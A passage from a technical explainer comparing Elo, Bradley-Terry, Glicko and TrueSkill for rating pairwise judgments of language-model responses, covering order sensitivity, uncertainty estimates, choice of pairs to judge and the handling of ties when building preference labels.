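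The cause is slow convergence. B's losses to A pull its rating down quickly, while C's rating falls only later, as B keeps winning more often than its lowered rating predicts. Even after 1,000 judgments per pair, Elo's expected updates, calculated without randomness, leave C about 15 points ahead. More shuffles would only give a more precise estimate of this wrong average. In this design, Bradley-Terry ranks B above C whenever B wins most of the comparisons between them. Slow convergence is a worse problem for individual responses, which may have only seven judgments each.

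Elo has better theoretical support when there are many judgments. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti show that, under a wide range of conditions, an estimate built from Elo ratings can match the best known error guarantees for methods that use all the results at once. The guaranteed error shrinks as judgments accumulate, so the guarantee is of little use with only seven judgments.

Averaged Elo and Bradley-Terry can also disagree on real data. *am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 4,321 Chatbot Arena votes covering 20 models, averaging Elo over 1,000 shuffles of the votes. Elo ranked Koala-13B above Vicuna-7B, while Bradley-Terry ranked Vicuna higher. Neither model clearly beat the other head to head, and both had beaten stronger models equally often. Vicuna had lost less often, while Koala had many wins over weak models, which the researchers think Elo overvalued. Their explanation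 is plausible, but the two methods predicted votes almost equally well, with mean squared errors of 0.1238 for Elo and 0.1234 for Bradley-Terry, so prediction accuracy gives little reason to prefer either ranking.

Shuffling also cannot correct for order when earlier judgments determined which pairs the judges saw later. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) uses Elo to rate 1,717 acts from a language model's choices between them. After 515 comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, a scheduler picks new pairs partly by their current ratings. Different early ratings would have led to different later pairs, and shuffling the finished record does not add the comparisons that were never made. Fitting Bradley-Terry to that record makes the final scores independent of its order, but does not add the missing comparisons either.

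A developer can avoid this by choosing all the pairs in advance, as *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) did. It still updated the Elo ratings in the order the comparisons came back, so a slow server reply could change a paper's rating.

### Why Chatbot Arena changed its method

Chatbot Arena launched in May 2023 with Elo ratings and moved to Bradley-Terry that December. LMSYS, the research group behind the site, explained the move in a blog post, *Chatbot Arena* (2023). The site's first Elo ratings had varied considerably. The group tried to find a K-factor that kept ratings stable while letting new models climb quickly, then settled on averaging ratings over 1,000 shuffles of the match order. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reproduces a demonstration from the site of how much ratings moved when the same matches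 ran in reverse.

LMSYS gave two reasons why Elo did not suit its Arena data. Elo lets people around the world update ratings without a central record, but the Arena had every vote in one place. Elo also allows for players whose strength changes, but most of the models were static. Bradley-Terry uses the full record and assumes fixed strengths.

Elo and Bradley-Terry gave very similar average ratings and almost identical rankings, so the switch mainly improved the confidence intervals. LMSYS had computed the old intervals from the same 1,000 shuffles. They were too wide because they showed how much ratings could vary from one order to another, rather than how uncertain the average was. Under Bradley-Terry, the intervals reflected the number of votes, so new models with few votes had wider ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still describes Elo intervals based on 1,000 random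 resamples of the judgments, which also mix order effects with real uncertainty about the models, but it recommends Bradley-Terry when the full history is available.

*GenAI Arena* (2024) and *SciArena* (2025) also use Bradley-Terry because Elo ratings depend on the order of the judgments, and *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) reports both. The same argument for Bradley-Terry applies to rating responses, since a developer usually has all the judgments before making any labels.

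### When recent judgments deserve more weight

In chess, sensitivity to order is useful because players' strength changes. At K = 32, a result's influence on a rating halves after about 15 more games against similar opponents. At K = 4, which *MedArena* (2026) uses to compare medical chatbots, it takes about 120 games. The US Chess Federation lowers K for players with long records because their strength changes more slowly. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual evaluation of language models, rejects this reason for order sensitivity when models have fixed weights, and the reason applies even less to a fixed piece of text.

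The people who judge responses can change during a project, and so can their instructions. If a developer rewrites the guidelines halfway through to penalize padding, later judgments come closer to what the developer wants the reward model to learn, so it is reasonable to give them more weight.

Elo is a poor way to discount judgments made under old guidelines, because a judgment loses influence as the same response gets more judgments, regardless of how much time has passed. A response that nobody judged after the guidelines changed keeps its old rating in full, while one with 15 new judgments has lost about half the influence of its old ones. A developer can instead fit Bradley-Terry with a chosen weight on each judgment, for example counting those made under the old guidelines as half. The order of judgments within each period then has no effect. If the old guidelines were wrong, it is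 better to discard those judgments and collect new ones.

A change of annotators is a weaker reason to favor recent judgments, because the people who happened to work last may be no better than those who worked first. Liu and colleagues model the annotators directly, giving each annotator k a number θ that multiplies the difference in scores:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma\big(\theta_k (r_i - r_j)\big)$$

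A value near zero means the annotator's votes are close to random relative to the scores, and a negative value means the annotator tends to vote against the overall ranking. On votes from 42 people who had each cast at least 50, the method reduced prediction error slightly, from 0.1234 to 0.1208. When the researchers corrupted some annotators' votes, nearly all of those annotators got negative values. The method needs many votes per person, and it could treat a legitimate minority taste as an error.

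Changes in the pool of items are harder to separate from changes in the judges. LMSYS found that the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 1201 and the June version 1152. It suggested that the Arena's users might have changed, that the March version had never been compared with the newest models, or that people really preferred it. LMSYS then brought the March version back, and it still performed well in its first 1,000 new votes, which counts against the first two explanations. But the direct comparisons between the two versions that Boubdir and colleagues later drew from Arena data split 51 to 49, which implies a rating gap of about 7 points instead of 49.

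Those scores came from Bradley-Terry, which ignores the order of judgments, but time still affected them. The best safeguard is to have the same people judge old and new responses together, in random order and under the same guidelines.

### Rating periods and TrueSkill Through Time

Glicko handles order by grouping results into rating periods. It treats all results within a period as simultaneous and computes every update from the ratings at the start of the period. If the three-response cycle falls within one period, all three responses stay at exactly 1500.

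A developer could therefore put a finished set of judgments into a single period, but if every response starts with the same rating and uncertainty, beating a weak response raises a rating as much as beating a strong one. In the earlier example where judges never compared A with C, a single Glicko period ranks B first, as win rate does, whereas Bradley-Terry ranks A first because most of B's wins were against the weak response C. Splitting the judgments into several periods allows Glicko to adjust for opponents' strength, but the result then depends on which judgments fall into which period. With one judgment per period, Glicko updates ratings after each judgment, as Elo does.

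TrueSkill also updates after each result. With its usual starting values, and no allowance for ties or for skill that changes over time, the cycle ends with C at 25.11, B at 25.04 and A at 22.90. Elo gives the same ranking, but the effect is much larger under TrueSkill because it makes big changes while it has little information about an item. The final scores imply a 59% chance that C would beat A again, compared with 50.3% under Elo. TrueSkill's updates shrink as its uncertainty falls, so over a long record it favors recent results less than Elo with a fixed K does.

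TrueSkill's estimates depend on the order of judgments because it approximates Bayesian updating to keep the calculation fast. After every result, it stores a separate bell curve for each item, which discards information about how the items' strengths are related. For example, once A has beaten B, new evidence that B is strong should also raise the estimate of A, but a standard TrueSkill update changes only the items in the current match. Exact Bayesian updating on a fixed set of results gives the same answer in any order, as long as the items don't change.

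TrueSkill Through Time, a 2007 extension, makes that correction by passing information forward and backward through the whole history of results until the scores stop changing, so a later win by B can raise A's earlier score. In chess, the method can estimate how each player's strength changed over the years. For responses, the developer can set the allowance for change to zero, which gives the three members of the cycle equal final scores. With that setting, the method works much like Bradley-Terry with a prior, but uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one.

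## How Glicko and TrueSkill handle uncertainty

An Elo rating does not show how many comparisons it is based on. At K = 32, a response that won its only comparison has 1516 points, and a response with 50 comparisons can have the same rating. Glicko and TrueSkill keep a second number for each item, which measures how uncertain its rating is and sets how much the next result changes that rating. A developer can also use this number when picking the chosen and rejected responses, which sometimes changes the pick.

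### Glicko step by step

Chess organizations rate tens of thousands of players, and fitting a full statistical model of changing strength to all of them is slow. Glickman (1999), in *Parameter Estimation in Large Dynamic Paired Comparison Experiments*, derived an approximation that needs no iteration. It represents each player's strength as a normal distribution whose mean is the rating, r, and whose standard deviation is the rating deviation, RD. New players usually start with a rating of 1500 and an RD of 350.

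The update begins with a discount for each opponent j whose strength is uncertain:

$$g(RD_j) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 3q^2 RD_j^2/\pi^2}}, \qquad q = \frac{\ln 10}{400} \approx 0.00576$$

The discount is 1 for an opponent of exactly known strength, 0.99 at a deviation of 50 and 0.67 at 350. It enters the expected score,

$$E_j = \frac{1}{1+10^{-g(RD_j)(r-r_j)/400}},$$

which it pulls toward 0.5, because a lead over an opponent of unknown strength may not be real.

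The next quantity is the amount of information in the results of the rating period:

$$\frac{1}{d^2} = q^2 \sum_j g(RD_j)^2 E_j (1-E_j)$$

Even matches add the most, since E(1 − E) is largest at 0.5. The new deviation and rating, with s equal to 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, are

$$RD' = \sqrt{\frac{1}{1/RD^2 + 1/d^2}}, \qquad r' = r + q\,RD'^2 \sum_j g(RD_j)(s_j - E_j).$$

The rating formula has the same "result minus expectation" term as Elo, with q·RD′²·g in place of the K-factor.

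Suppose two new responses, both rated 1500 with a deviation of 350, are compared once. Here g is 0.669 and E is 0.5. The starting uncertainty contributes 1/350², or 8.16 millionths, to the new inverse squared deviation, and the judgment adds 3.71 millionths, so the new deviation is 290. The winner rises by 162 points to 1662 and the loser falls to 1338, whereas Elo with K = 32 moves each of them 16 points. Glicko's effective K-factor is 324 in this case and drops to 14 when both responses have a deviation of 50. The English Chess Federation's *Elo vs Glicko* (2012) describes this in Elo's terms as an active player having a lower K than a less active one.

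The two ratings in a match can change by different amounts. If a new response beats an established one rated 1500 with a deviation of 50, the new response gains 175 points and the established one loses only 5.

On Elo's curve, the 324-point gap between the two new responses would mean an 87% chance that the winner wins again. But both ratings are still very uncertain. Glickman's *Glicko-Boost* gives a formula for the expected score that applies the discount to the combined deviation of both responses, √(290² + 290²), which lowers the chance to 76%.

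Between rating periods the deviation grows, because a player's strength may have changed:

$$RD \leftarrow \min\left(\sqrt{RD^2 + c^2},\; 350\right)$$

The federation or developer chooses c by deciding how long a player must be inactive before their rating is as uncertain as a new player's. For a deviation of 50 to return to 350 after 100 inactive periods, c must be about 35. When the item being rated is a response, c should be zero because the response's text doesn't change over time.

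*Glicko-Boost* also adjusts for opponents' strength within a single rating period, which plain Glicko cannot do when the responses are new. It runs the update twice from the same starting point, and the second run uses the opponents' ratings from the first. In the earlier example, where A won six of ten judgments against B and never met C, the first run puts B at 1640 and A at 1585. The second puts A at 1712 and B at 1527. This matches the Bradley-Terry order, but the gap is too large.

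Glicko-2 replaces the constant c with a third number for each player, the volatility σ. Each period widens the deviation φ to √(φ² + σ²), on a scale where one unit is 174 Elo points. The volatility rises when results are more surprising than φ, σ and the luck of a few games would explain, and falls when they are less surprising. A separate constant limits how fast the volatility changes. According to the documentation of PlayerRatings' *glicko2*, a function for the statistics language R, Glickman suggests a value between 0.3 and 1.2. Glickman (2000), in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, wanted ratings to respond to sudden surges in skill, but a fixed text has no such surges. If a response with a high rating suddenly loses three times, the likely causes are a different set of judges or noise, and a larger deviation would only give the noise more weight.

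With few judgments, though, Glicko-2 hardly differs from Glicko. A common starting volatility is 0.06, about 10 points, which raises a deviation of 350 only to 350.2. Glickman advises having at least 10 to 15 games per player in a rating period, according to the software library glicko2.js, but if eight responses are each compared once with every other, each has only seven comparisons. *Lichess ratings are not Glicko-2* criticizes the chess site Lichess for updating ratings after every game instead of following this advice. Some players have also learned to exploit volatility.

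### TrueSkill's bell curves

*TrueSkill*, by Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, presents a rating system for Xbox Live, where many matches involve teams or more than two players. It describes each player's skill with a bell curve that has mean μ and standard deviation σ. In each match, the player's performance varies around that skill with standard deviation β, and the higher performance wins. Two performances within a set margin of each other count as a tie, but the formulas below leave out ties. A response doesn't change between comparisons, so here β has to represent differences between judges and the mistakes they make.

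The chance that A beats B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{c}\right), \qquad c^2 = 2\beta^2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2,$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. This c has nothing to do with Glicko's.

After a result, Bayes' rule multiplies the old curve for each skill by the probability of that result at each possible skill. The product is no longer a bell curve. TrueSkill replaces it with the bell curve that has the same mean and variance, and uses that as the starting point for the next match. For two players, the whole procedure comes down to a few formulas. If W beats L,

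$$t = \frac{\mu_W-\mu_L}{c}, \qquad v = \frac{N(t)}{\Phi(t)}, \qquad w = v(v+t),$$

$$\mu_W \leftarrow \mu_W + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{c}\,v, \qquad \mu_L \leftarrow \mu_L - \frac{\sigma_L^2}{c}\,v, \qquad \sigma_i^2 \leftarrow \sigma_i^2\left(1 - \frac{\sigma_i^2}{c^2}\,w\right),$$

where N is the height of the standard bell curve and the last formula applies to both players. The factor v is large after an upset and close to zero after an expected win. Matches with more than two teams require TrueSkill to repeat such updates between teams on neighboring ranks until the numbers settle.

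Xbox Live started players at μ = 25 and σ = 25/3, or 8.33, with β at half of σ. When two new responses with these starting values are compared, c is 13.2 and v is 0.80. The winner rises to 29.2, the loser falls to 20.8, and each σ drops to 7.2. The Python package trueskill assumes by default that 10% of matches end in a tie, which makes a win slightly stronger evidence and raises the winner to 29.4.

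In TrueSkill, a lead of β gives a 76% chance of winning, the same as a 200-point lead in Elo, so one TrueSkill point equals about 48 Elo points. TrueSkill's first update is therefore about 200 Elo points, somewhat more than Glicko's 162. Both systems then give the winner a 76% chance of winning a rematch.

TrueSkill ignores the correlation that a result creates between two items' scores, so it overstates the uncertainty about the gap between them. After one judgment, its two curves imply an 80% chance that the winner is truly the better response, while an exact calculation with the same assumptions gives 85%. Preference labels depend on the gap, so a developer who keeps only pairs above a confidence threshold will discard more of them than necessary.

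### How well TrueSkill predicts

Herbrich and colleagues compared TrueSkill with Elo, using a K-factor of 24, on thousands of matches from the beta version of the shooter *Halo 2*. In one-on-one games, TrueSkill predicted the wrong winner 32.4% of the time and Elo 33.2%. Elo did slightly better with small teams. The one-on-one gap was wider when each system predicted only the 20% of games that the other rated most evenly matched, with TrueSkill wrong 30.8% of the time and Elo 40.6%. Because the two systems predicted different games in that test, it mainly shows that TrueSkill was better at identifying even matches, which is what Xbox Live used it for.

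*TrueSkill 2* (Minka, Cleven and Zaykov, 2018), which describes Microsoft's successor to TrueSkill, reports that the original correctly predicted 52% of *Halo 5* match outcomes, barely better than a coin flip between two teams, while the new version predicted 68%. Minka et al. criticized the original for using only the winner and loser of each game. TrueSkill 2 adds the number of kills, the player's experience, squad membership, the tendency to quit and skill in other game modes.

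That kind of evidence would also have helped Elo or Glicko, so the 16 percentage points don't measure how well TrueSkill handles uncertainty. They suggest that the information a rating system leaves out, such as the text of a response, can matter more than the choice of system.

### Why a fixed response needs no drift

Before each match, TrueSkill widens every participant's curve a little by adding a drift term to the variance:

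$$\sigma^2 \leftarrow \sigma^2 + \tau^2, \qquad \tau = \frac{25}{300} \approx 0.083$$

Drift was a late addition to TrueSkill. Winn's *Allowing the skills to vary* reports that beta testers who had played a lot and improved found their scores stuck at low values. The uncertainty in their skill estimates had become so small that new results barely changed them. Winn reproduces the problem by simulating a player, Elliot, whose skill rises in steps while the skills of 99 opponents stay the same. Elliot's estimated skill follows the true skill closely with drift but lags far behind without it.

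A response cannot improve with practice, so the drift term τ models a change that never happens. With τ set to zero, TrueSkill still updates its estimate after every judgment, but it treats the response's quality as fixed, and the uncertainty σ can shrink toward zero as evidence builds up. Winn notes that people often mistake updating after each result for allowing skill itself to change.

With the default drift, σ levels off at about 0.8 in even matches between equally tested responses, and every further judgment moves each score by roughly 0.08. The drift has a negligible effect when there are few judgments. After seven even matches, σ is about 3.7, so the variance is 14, of which the drift accounts for about 0.05 at most. A developer who leaves the default on by mistake will therefore rarely change a label. The drift matters more for whole AI models with long records. Gould, Mlodozeniec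 and Brown (2025), in *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval*, ranked language models with TrueSkill's default starting values. For one set of comparisons, they reported scores averaged over the last 100 updates, which smooths out the movement from individual judgments.

### When uncertainty changes the label

Suppose response A has won its only judgment, while B has had many. Their TrueSkill scores, and three ways to rank them, are:

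| | A (one win) | B (many judgments) | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ | 7.2 | 1.5 | |
| Mean, μ | 29.4 | 27.0 | A |
| Lower bound, μ − 3σ | 7.8 | 22.5 | B |
| Upper bound, μ + 3σ | 51.0 | 31.5 | A |

A developer who ranks by the mean labels A as chosen, but one who ranks by the lower bound labels B as chosen. Subtracting anything more than 0.42σ from the mean puts B ahead, so the second label doesn't depend on the multiplier being exactly 3.

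Xbox Live ranked players on its leaderboards by a lower bound on their skill, μ − 3σ. Herbrich and colleagues call this the 1% quantile, though in a normal distribution the chance of a skill below it is closer to 0.1%. They wanted the top places to go only to players who were highly skilled with high certainty. NAF's *Glicko Ranking*, from an association of Blood Bowl players, subtracts 2.5 deviations so that someone who has won every game at just two tournaments doesn't automatically lead the table.

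A leaderboard also has to give people a reason to keep playing. Winn notes that a player can climb just by playing a lot, because playing shrinks σ. When applied to responses, the same rule favors those the developer happened to judge most often.

For a preference label, the mean is usually a better guide than the lower bound. Under TrueSkill's assumptions, there is a 63% chance that A is better than B, so the lower-bound label is probably wrong. The mean already accounts for limited evidence, because it starts at 25 and a single win moves it only part of the way, so subtracting 3σ penalizes A a second time for the same lack of evidence.

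Using the lower bound makes sense when choosing a bad response does much more harm than missing a good one. This can happen if the developer also trains the language model to imitate the chosen response. B is then the safer choice because it is almost certainly decent.

The cautious rule for the rejected response uses the upper bound instead, and picks the response whose upper bound is lowest. Suppose C has a mean of 15 and a σ of 1.5 after many judgments, while nobody has judged D, which still has its initial mean of 25 and σ of 8.3. The upper bounds are 19.5 for C and 50 for D, so the rule rejects C. The lower bounds are 10.5 for C and 0 for D, so sorting by lower bound would reject D, even though it has never lost a comparison. A developer who sorts once by lower bound, then takes the chosen response from the top and the rejected response from the bottom, will therefore mark untested responses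 as bad.

It can be better to issue no label at all. The relevant quantity is the gap divided by its uncertainty:

$$z = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}$$

A z of 1.28 corresponds to 90% confidence that A is better. In the example, z is 0.33, which corresponds to 63%. A label that is right 63% of the time carries about 0.05 bits of information, compared with about half a bit for a 90% label and one bit for a certain label. Leaving out the 63% label loses little, though judging A against B directly would be better still. However, a strict threshold removes mostly close pairs, so the reward model gets few examples of fine distinctions.

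All of this depends on some responses having more judgments than others. In a balanced design rated in one Glicko period, every response ends with the same deviation, so the mean and the lower bound give the same ranking. With eight new responses and one judgment per pair, that deviation is 171 points, and each additional win raises a response's rating by 113 points.

TrueSkill's σ can vary a little even with equal numbers of comparisons. Microsoft Research gives an example of eight new players in a single match, which is like a labeler ranking eight responses at once. The winner ends with a mean of 36.8 and a σ of 5.7, and the runner-up with 32.2 and 5.1. The winner's σ is larger because no result limits that player's skill from above. Their lower bounds are 19.5 and 16.8, and ranking all eight players by lower bound gives the same order as ranking them by mean.

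Some TrueSkill users ignore σ once the ratings are computed. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) treats programming questions as players, and one question beats another when a language model reports more confidence in answering it. The researchers computed both Elo and TrueSkill scores and kept one strength per question, so σ affects only the size of the TrueSkill updates.

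### Uncertainty for Bradley-Terry

Bradley-Terry scores can come with uncertainty too, and statisticians have several ways to compute it.

The quickest uses the curvature of the likelihood. If the likelihood falls steeply on either side of the best score, the data allow little else; if it is nearly flat, many scores fit almost as well. For a single pair with n judgments, of which one response won a share p, the standard error of the gap in logits is

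$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}.$$

If A wins six of ten, the gap is 70 Elo points with a standard error of 112, so a 95% interval runs from about −149 to +290. With more than two responses, the same calculation uses a matrix of second derivatives, which also captures how the scores depend on one another. Using that matrix to compute the interval for the difference between two responses' scores is more accurate than checking whether their separate intervals overlap, which ignores this dependence.

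When eight similar responses are each compared once with every other, a one-win lead corresponds to about 87 rating points, but the standard error of the gap between any two responses is about 174. A lead reaches two standard errors only at four wins, for example 5–2 against 1–6. Many labels from a single round of judgments are therefore closer to guesses than their precise scores suggest, whichever system computed them.

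The curvature method gives an infinite standard error for a response that has won everything, because p(1 − p) is then zero. The bootstrap can instead show too little uncertainty when there are few judgments. It draws judgments at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, until the new set is as large as the old one, then refits the scores. It does this perhaps 1,000 times, and the spread of the refitted scores gives the interval. For the pair that split six to four, A is ahead in 63% of the samples, tied in 20% and behind in 17%. But a response that won its only judgment wins in every sample that includes that judgment, so the bootstrap shows no uncertainty about which response is ahead, even though doubt is greatest when there is only one judgment.

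Adding a prior fixes both faults and makes Bradley-Terry a Bayesian model like Glicko and TrueSkill. *A Bayesian approach to paired comparison experimentation* develops a family of priors for Bradley-Terry whose settings have a direct interpretation, and uses the estimated strengths to rank the items. With Newman's prior of one fictitious win and one fictitious loss per response, the winner of a single judgment has an 81% chance of being the better response, compared with 79% under Glicko and 80% under TrueSkill. If uncertainty is the only reason to switch to Glicko or TrueSkill, a developer with a finished set of judgments can instead use Bradley-Terry with a prior, which has the advantage that the order of judgments doesn't affect the result.

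None of these intervals covers every source of error. The simple versions treat judgments as independent, although one person may have made 50 of them. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, reviews models that allow for this dependence and finds them more realistic but numerically difficult. It is simpler to bootstrap whole annotators instead of single judgments, which widens the interval if annotators differ in taste.

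### Choosing the next pair to judge

Uncertainty estimates are most useful while judgments are still being collected. There are 40,320 ways to order eight responses, so even judges who never make mistakes would need at least 16 judgments to identify one order. Microsoft Research estimates that variation in performance can eventually remove 75% of the information in a game, which would raise the minimum to about 62 judgments. Comparing every pair once takes only 28 judgments, so it could help to choose carefully which pairs those 28 judgments compare.

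Xbox Live chose opponents by a measure of match quality:

$$\text{quality} = \sqrt{\frac{2\beta^2}{c^2}}\;\exp\left(-\frac{(\mu_A-\mu_B)^2}{2c^2}\right)$$

A developer who uses TrueSkill to rate responses should not also use its matchmaking rule to choose which pairs to judge, because the rule can favor pairs whose comparison reveals little. Herbrich and colleagues argue that good matchmaking and informative matches go together, since an unpredictable result is both fun and instructive, but this is only partly true for choosing judgments. The match quality formula gives 0.94 to two responses with equal means and a σ of 1.5, and only 0.45 to two new ones, yet the first match would reveal about 0.05 bits about the two skills and the second about 0.54 bits. Both results are equally unpredictable, but between two well-tested responses the unpredictability comes almost entirely from the judges,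 so one more verdict adds little information.

A better rule is to pick the pair whose result is expected to reduce the uncertainty most. For A and B in the table, a direct judgment would provide about 0.35 bits of information. If A won, the chance that A is better would rise from 63% to 84%. If B won, B would become the favorite at 71%, and the label based on the means would flip.

*ActiveUltraFeedback*, the 2026 study of preference data mentioned earlier, aims instead for one good training pair per prompt, not a full ranking. An uncertain response often produces the highest or lowest random draw, so the judge sees it often. Once the ranges of plausible rewards narrow, the method settles on pairs that differ a lot. These pairs are easy to judge and give reliable labels, but they give little information about the order of the responses in the middle.

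*Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) uses TrueSkill's σ to help choose which system prompts to try next. System prompts are the standing instructions a language model receives. The method keeps a population of them and ranks several against each other in each round of training. It then draws the next round's prompts at random, favoring those with a higher μ plus a multiple of σ, so a barely tested prompt gets more chances. A revised prompt inherits its parent's μ but gets a larger σ, because the edit may have helped or hurt. Some drift would be defensible here, since the model that follows the prompts changes during training.

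Choosing pairs this way leaves some responses with many more judgments than others. Ranking by the mean and ranking by the lower bound disagree when this happens, so a developer who selects pairs by uncertainty should choose the labeling rule before collecting the data.

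## Ties

Elo scores a tie as S = ½. At K = 32, a response with a 200-point lead loses about 8 points when it ties, and its opponent gains 8. A tie between equally rated responses changes neither rating. Glicko also scores a tie as ½, but the tie reduces the rating deviations too. When two new responses tie, both ratings stay at 1500 and their deviations drop from 350 to 290, the same drop as after a win.

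Bradley-Terry gives ties no probability, so anyone fitting it must first decide how to handle them. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) lists three common ways: count a tie as half a win for each side, count it as a full win for each side, or drop it. Suppose response A wins six of ten judgments against response B, loses two and ties two. Half wins make the record 7–3 and put A 147 Elo points ahead. Full wins make it 8–4, a lead of 120 points, and dropping the ties leaves 6–2, a lead of 191. With only two responses, the treatment of ties can change the size of the lead but not which response is ahead.

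A tie usually counts as half a win for each response. In a balanced design, Bradley-Terry then ranks responses by wins plus half the ties, which is how chess tournaments rank players.

Half points also imply a particular rate of ties. *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* shows that Elo's update is a gradient step for a model that treats each game as two independent coin flips, weighted by the expected score. A player who wins both flips wins the game, and a split is a tie. Equal players would therefore tie half the time, more often than in most competitions. The paper adds an adjustable tie rate to Elo, but this improved predictions only slightly over ten seasons of English Premier League football.

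### Models that give ties their own probability

Two extensions of Bradley-Terry treat a tie as a third outcome. The Rao-Kupper model, from 1967, assumes that judges cannot perceive small differences. A response has to overcome a threshold α to win, and the remaining probability goes to a tie:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j - \alpha), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 1 - \sigma(r_i - r_j - \alpha) - \sigma(r_j - r_i - \alpha)$$

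Davidson's model, from 1970, makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. In terms of strengths p = e^r,

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j + \nu\sqrt{p_i p_j}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{p_i p_j}}{p_i + p_j + \nu\sqrt{p_i p_j}}.$$

With α = 0.69 in the Rao-Kupper model and ν = 1 in the Davidson model, the probability of a tie between equally rated responses is one third in both. At a rating gap of 200 points, it falls to 25% under Rao-Kupper and 30% under Davidson.

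The models differ more in how ties affect the scores. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) points out that Davidson's model splits into two questions, whether there is a winner and who it is, while Rao-Kupper's threshold affects both answers. *Tied Pools and Drawn Games* (2025) supports an old objection to this feature of Davidson's model, that ties don't affect the score gap when there are only two players. Suppose judges compare A and B 100 times, and A wins three, B wins one and 96 are ties. Davidson's model puts A 191 points ahead, the same as if the ties had never happened. Rao-Kupper puts A 97 points ahead, and counting each tie as half a win gives 7. But when more than two responses are compared, all pairs share one value of Davidson's tie parameter ν, so a pair that ties unusually often gets closer scores.

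TrueSkill resembles Rao-Kupper but uses a normal curve. It derives its draw margin ε, the gap within which two performances count as tied, from the expected share of ties. If 10% of matches between equals end in a tie, ε is 0.74 on the usual scale. When two new responses tie, both means stay at 25 and each σ falls from 8.33 to 6.46, whereas a win would lower it only to about 7.2. TrueSkill treats a tie as stronger evidence than a win because a tie places the two performances close together, while a win shows only which was higher. This is reasonable only if a tie means that the two responses are about equally good.

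### What a tie means

In chess, the chance of a draw depends on how strong both players are, as well as on how close they are in strength. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, examined 19,453 games between players rated within 200 points of each other. At the same rating gap, stronger pairs drew more often, plausibly because strong players make fewer mistakes. Easy prompts could similarly produce more ties between AI models, since two models of quite different ability can both answer them well.

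Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested this idea on three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena and its offshoots:

| Dataset | Votes | AI systems compared |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 106,000 | 55 text models |
| SearchArena | 24,000 | 13 search agents |
| VisionArena | 30,000 | 17 vision-language models |

Between 30% and 40% of the votes in each set were ties. The researchers ran Elo, Glicko-2, TrueSkill and an online version of Bradley-Terry, which updates after each vote as Elo does. Online Bradley-Terry treats a tie as a simultaneous win and loss, which gives ties twice the weight of Elo's half point. Each system went through the votes in order and predicted each result, including ties, before updating its ratings on it. The researchers then repeated the run without updating on ties, but the systems still predicted them.

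Ignoring ties improved accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations of system and dataset. The average relative gain was 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley-Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the gain did not come from using less data. The versions that ignored ties also did better at every setting tested for how readily the systems predicted a tie, so the gain did not come from predicting wins better at the expense of ties.

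To see when ties occur, they also had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, score the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 LMArena prompts from 0 to 5. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on prompts with a difficulty of 0, and 1.35 times as likely on those with a subjectivity of 0. The gap between the two competing models' ratings hardly mattered. Ties were less likely only in the widest tenth of gaps, and then by 4% to 11%.

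The gains are small. On SearchArena, Elo's accuracy rose from 43.9% to 45.0%, still below the other three systems. The result also doesn't show that half wins put models in the wrong order. If 35% of votes are ties regardless of the gap between models, a model that wins 70% of the decisive votes gets 63% of the points, and its fitted lead shrinks from 147 Elo points to 92. The leads in all other pairs shrink too, so the ranking would usually stay the same.

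Other evidence suggests that ties do reflect closeness. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) studied pairs of Chatbot Arena models with at least 200 decisive votes. The median tie rate was 11.4% overall but 21.1% for close pairs, in which neither model won more than 60% of the decisive votes. Across pairs, tie rate and winning margin correlated at −0.575. Lee's tie rates are far below 30–40%, so the two studies probably used different data or counted ties differently. Lee also measured closeness from each pair's own votes, while Tang, Zhang and colleagues used overall ratings.

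Another approach is to keep the ties and model them explicitly. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli et al., 2024) uses the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models because ties are frequent when people compare chatbots and plain Bradley-Terry cannot represent them. Both models make a tie more likely the closer the two scores are. That assumption fits Lee's results but poorly fits those of Tang, Zhang and colleagues, where the rating gap hardly affected how often models tied.

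These studies rate whole models, and the easy-prompt problem largely disappears when the rated items are responses to a single prompt. If the prompt is easy and both responses are right, a tie is little evidence about the models that wrote them, but it correctly records that the responses are equally good. Ties are a more serious problem when the judge cannot tell which response is better. Someone who can't follow either of two long proofs may call them a tie even though one is wrong, and counting that tie as half a win for each would pull their scores together. The contractors who compared video clips for Christiano and colleagues had separate answers for "equally good" and "cannot compare". With such an interface, a developer can count the first as half a win for each response and drop the second.

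### How a tie can change another label

A tie between two responses can affect whether one of them is rated above a third. Suppose five people judge each pair among A, B and C. All five call A and B a tie. C beats A 3–2, and B beats C 4–1. The table shows how Bradley-Terry and its extensions rate A against C.

| Treatment of the ties | A's lead over C, in Elo points | Chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Half wins | +24 | A |
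| Davidson | +37 | A |
| Rao-Kupper | +62 | A |
| Dropped | −70 | C |

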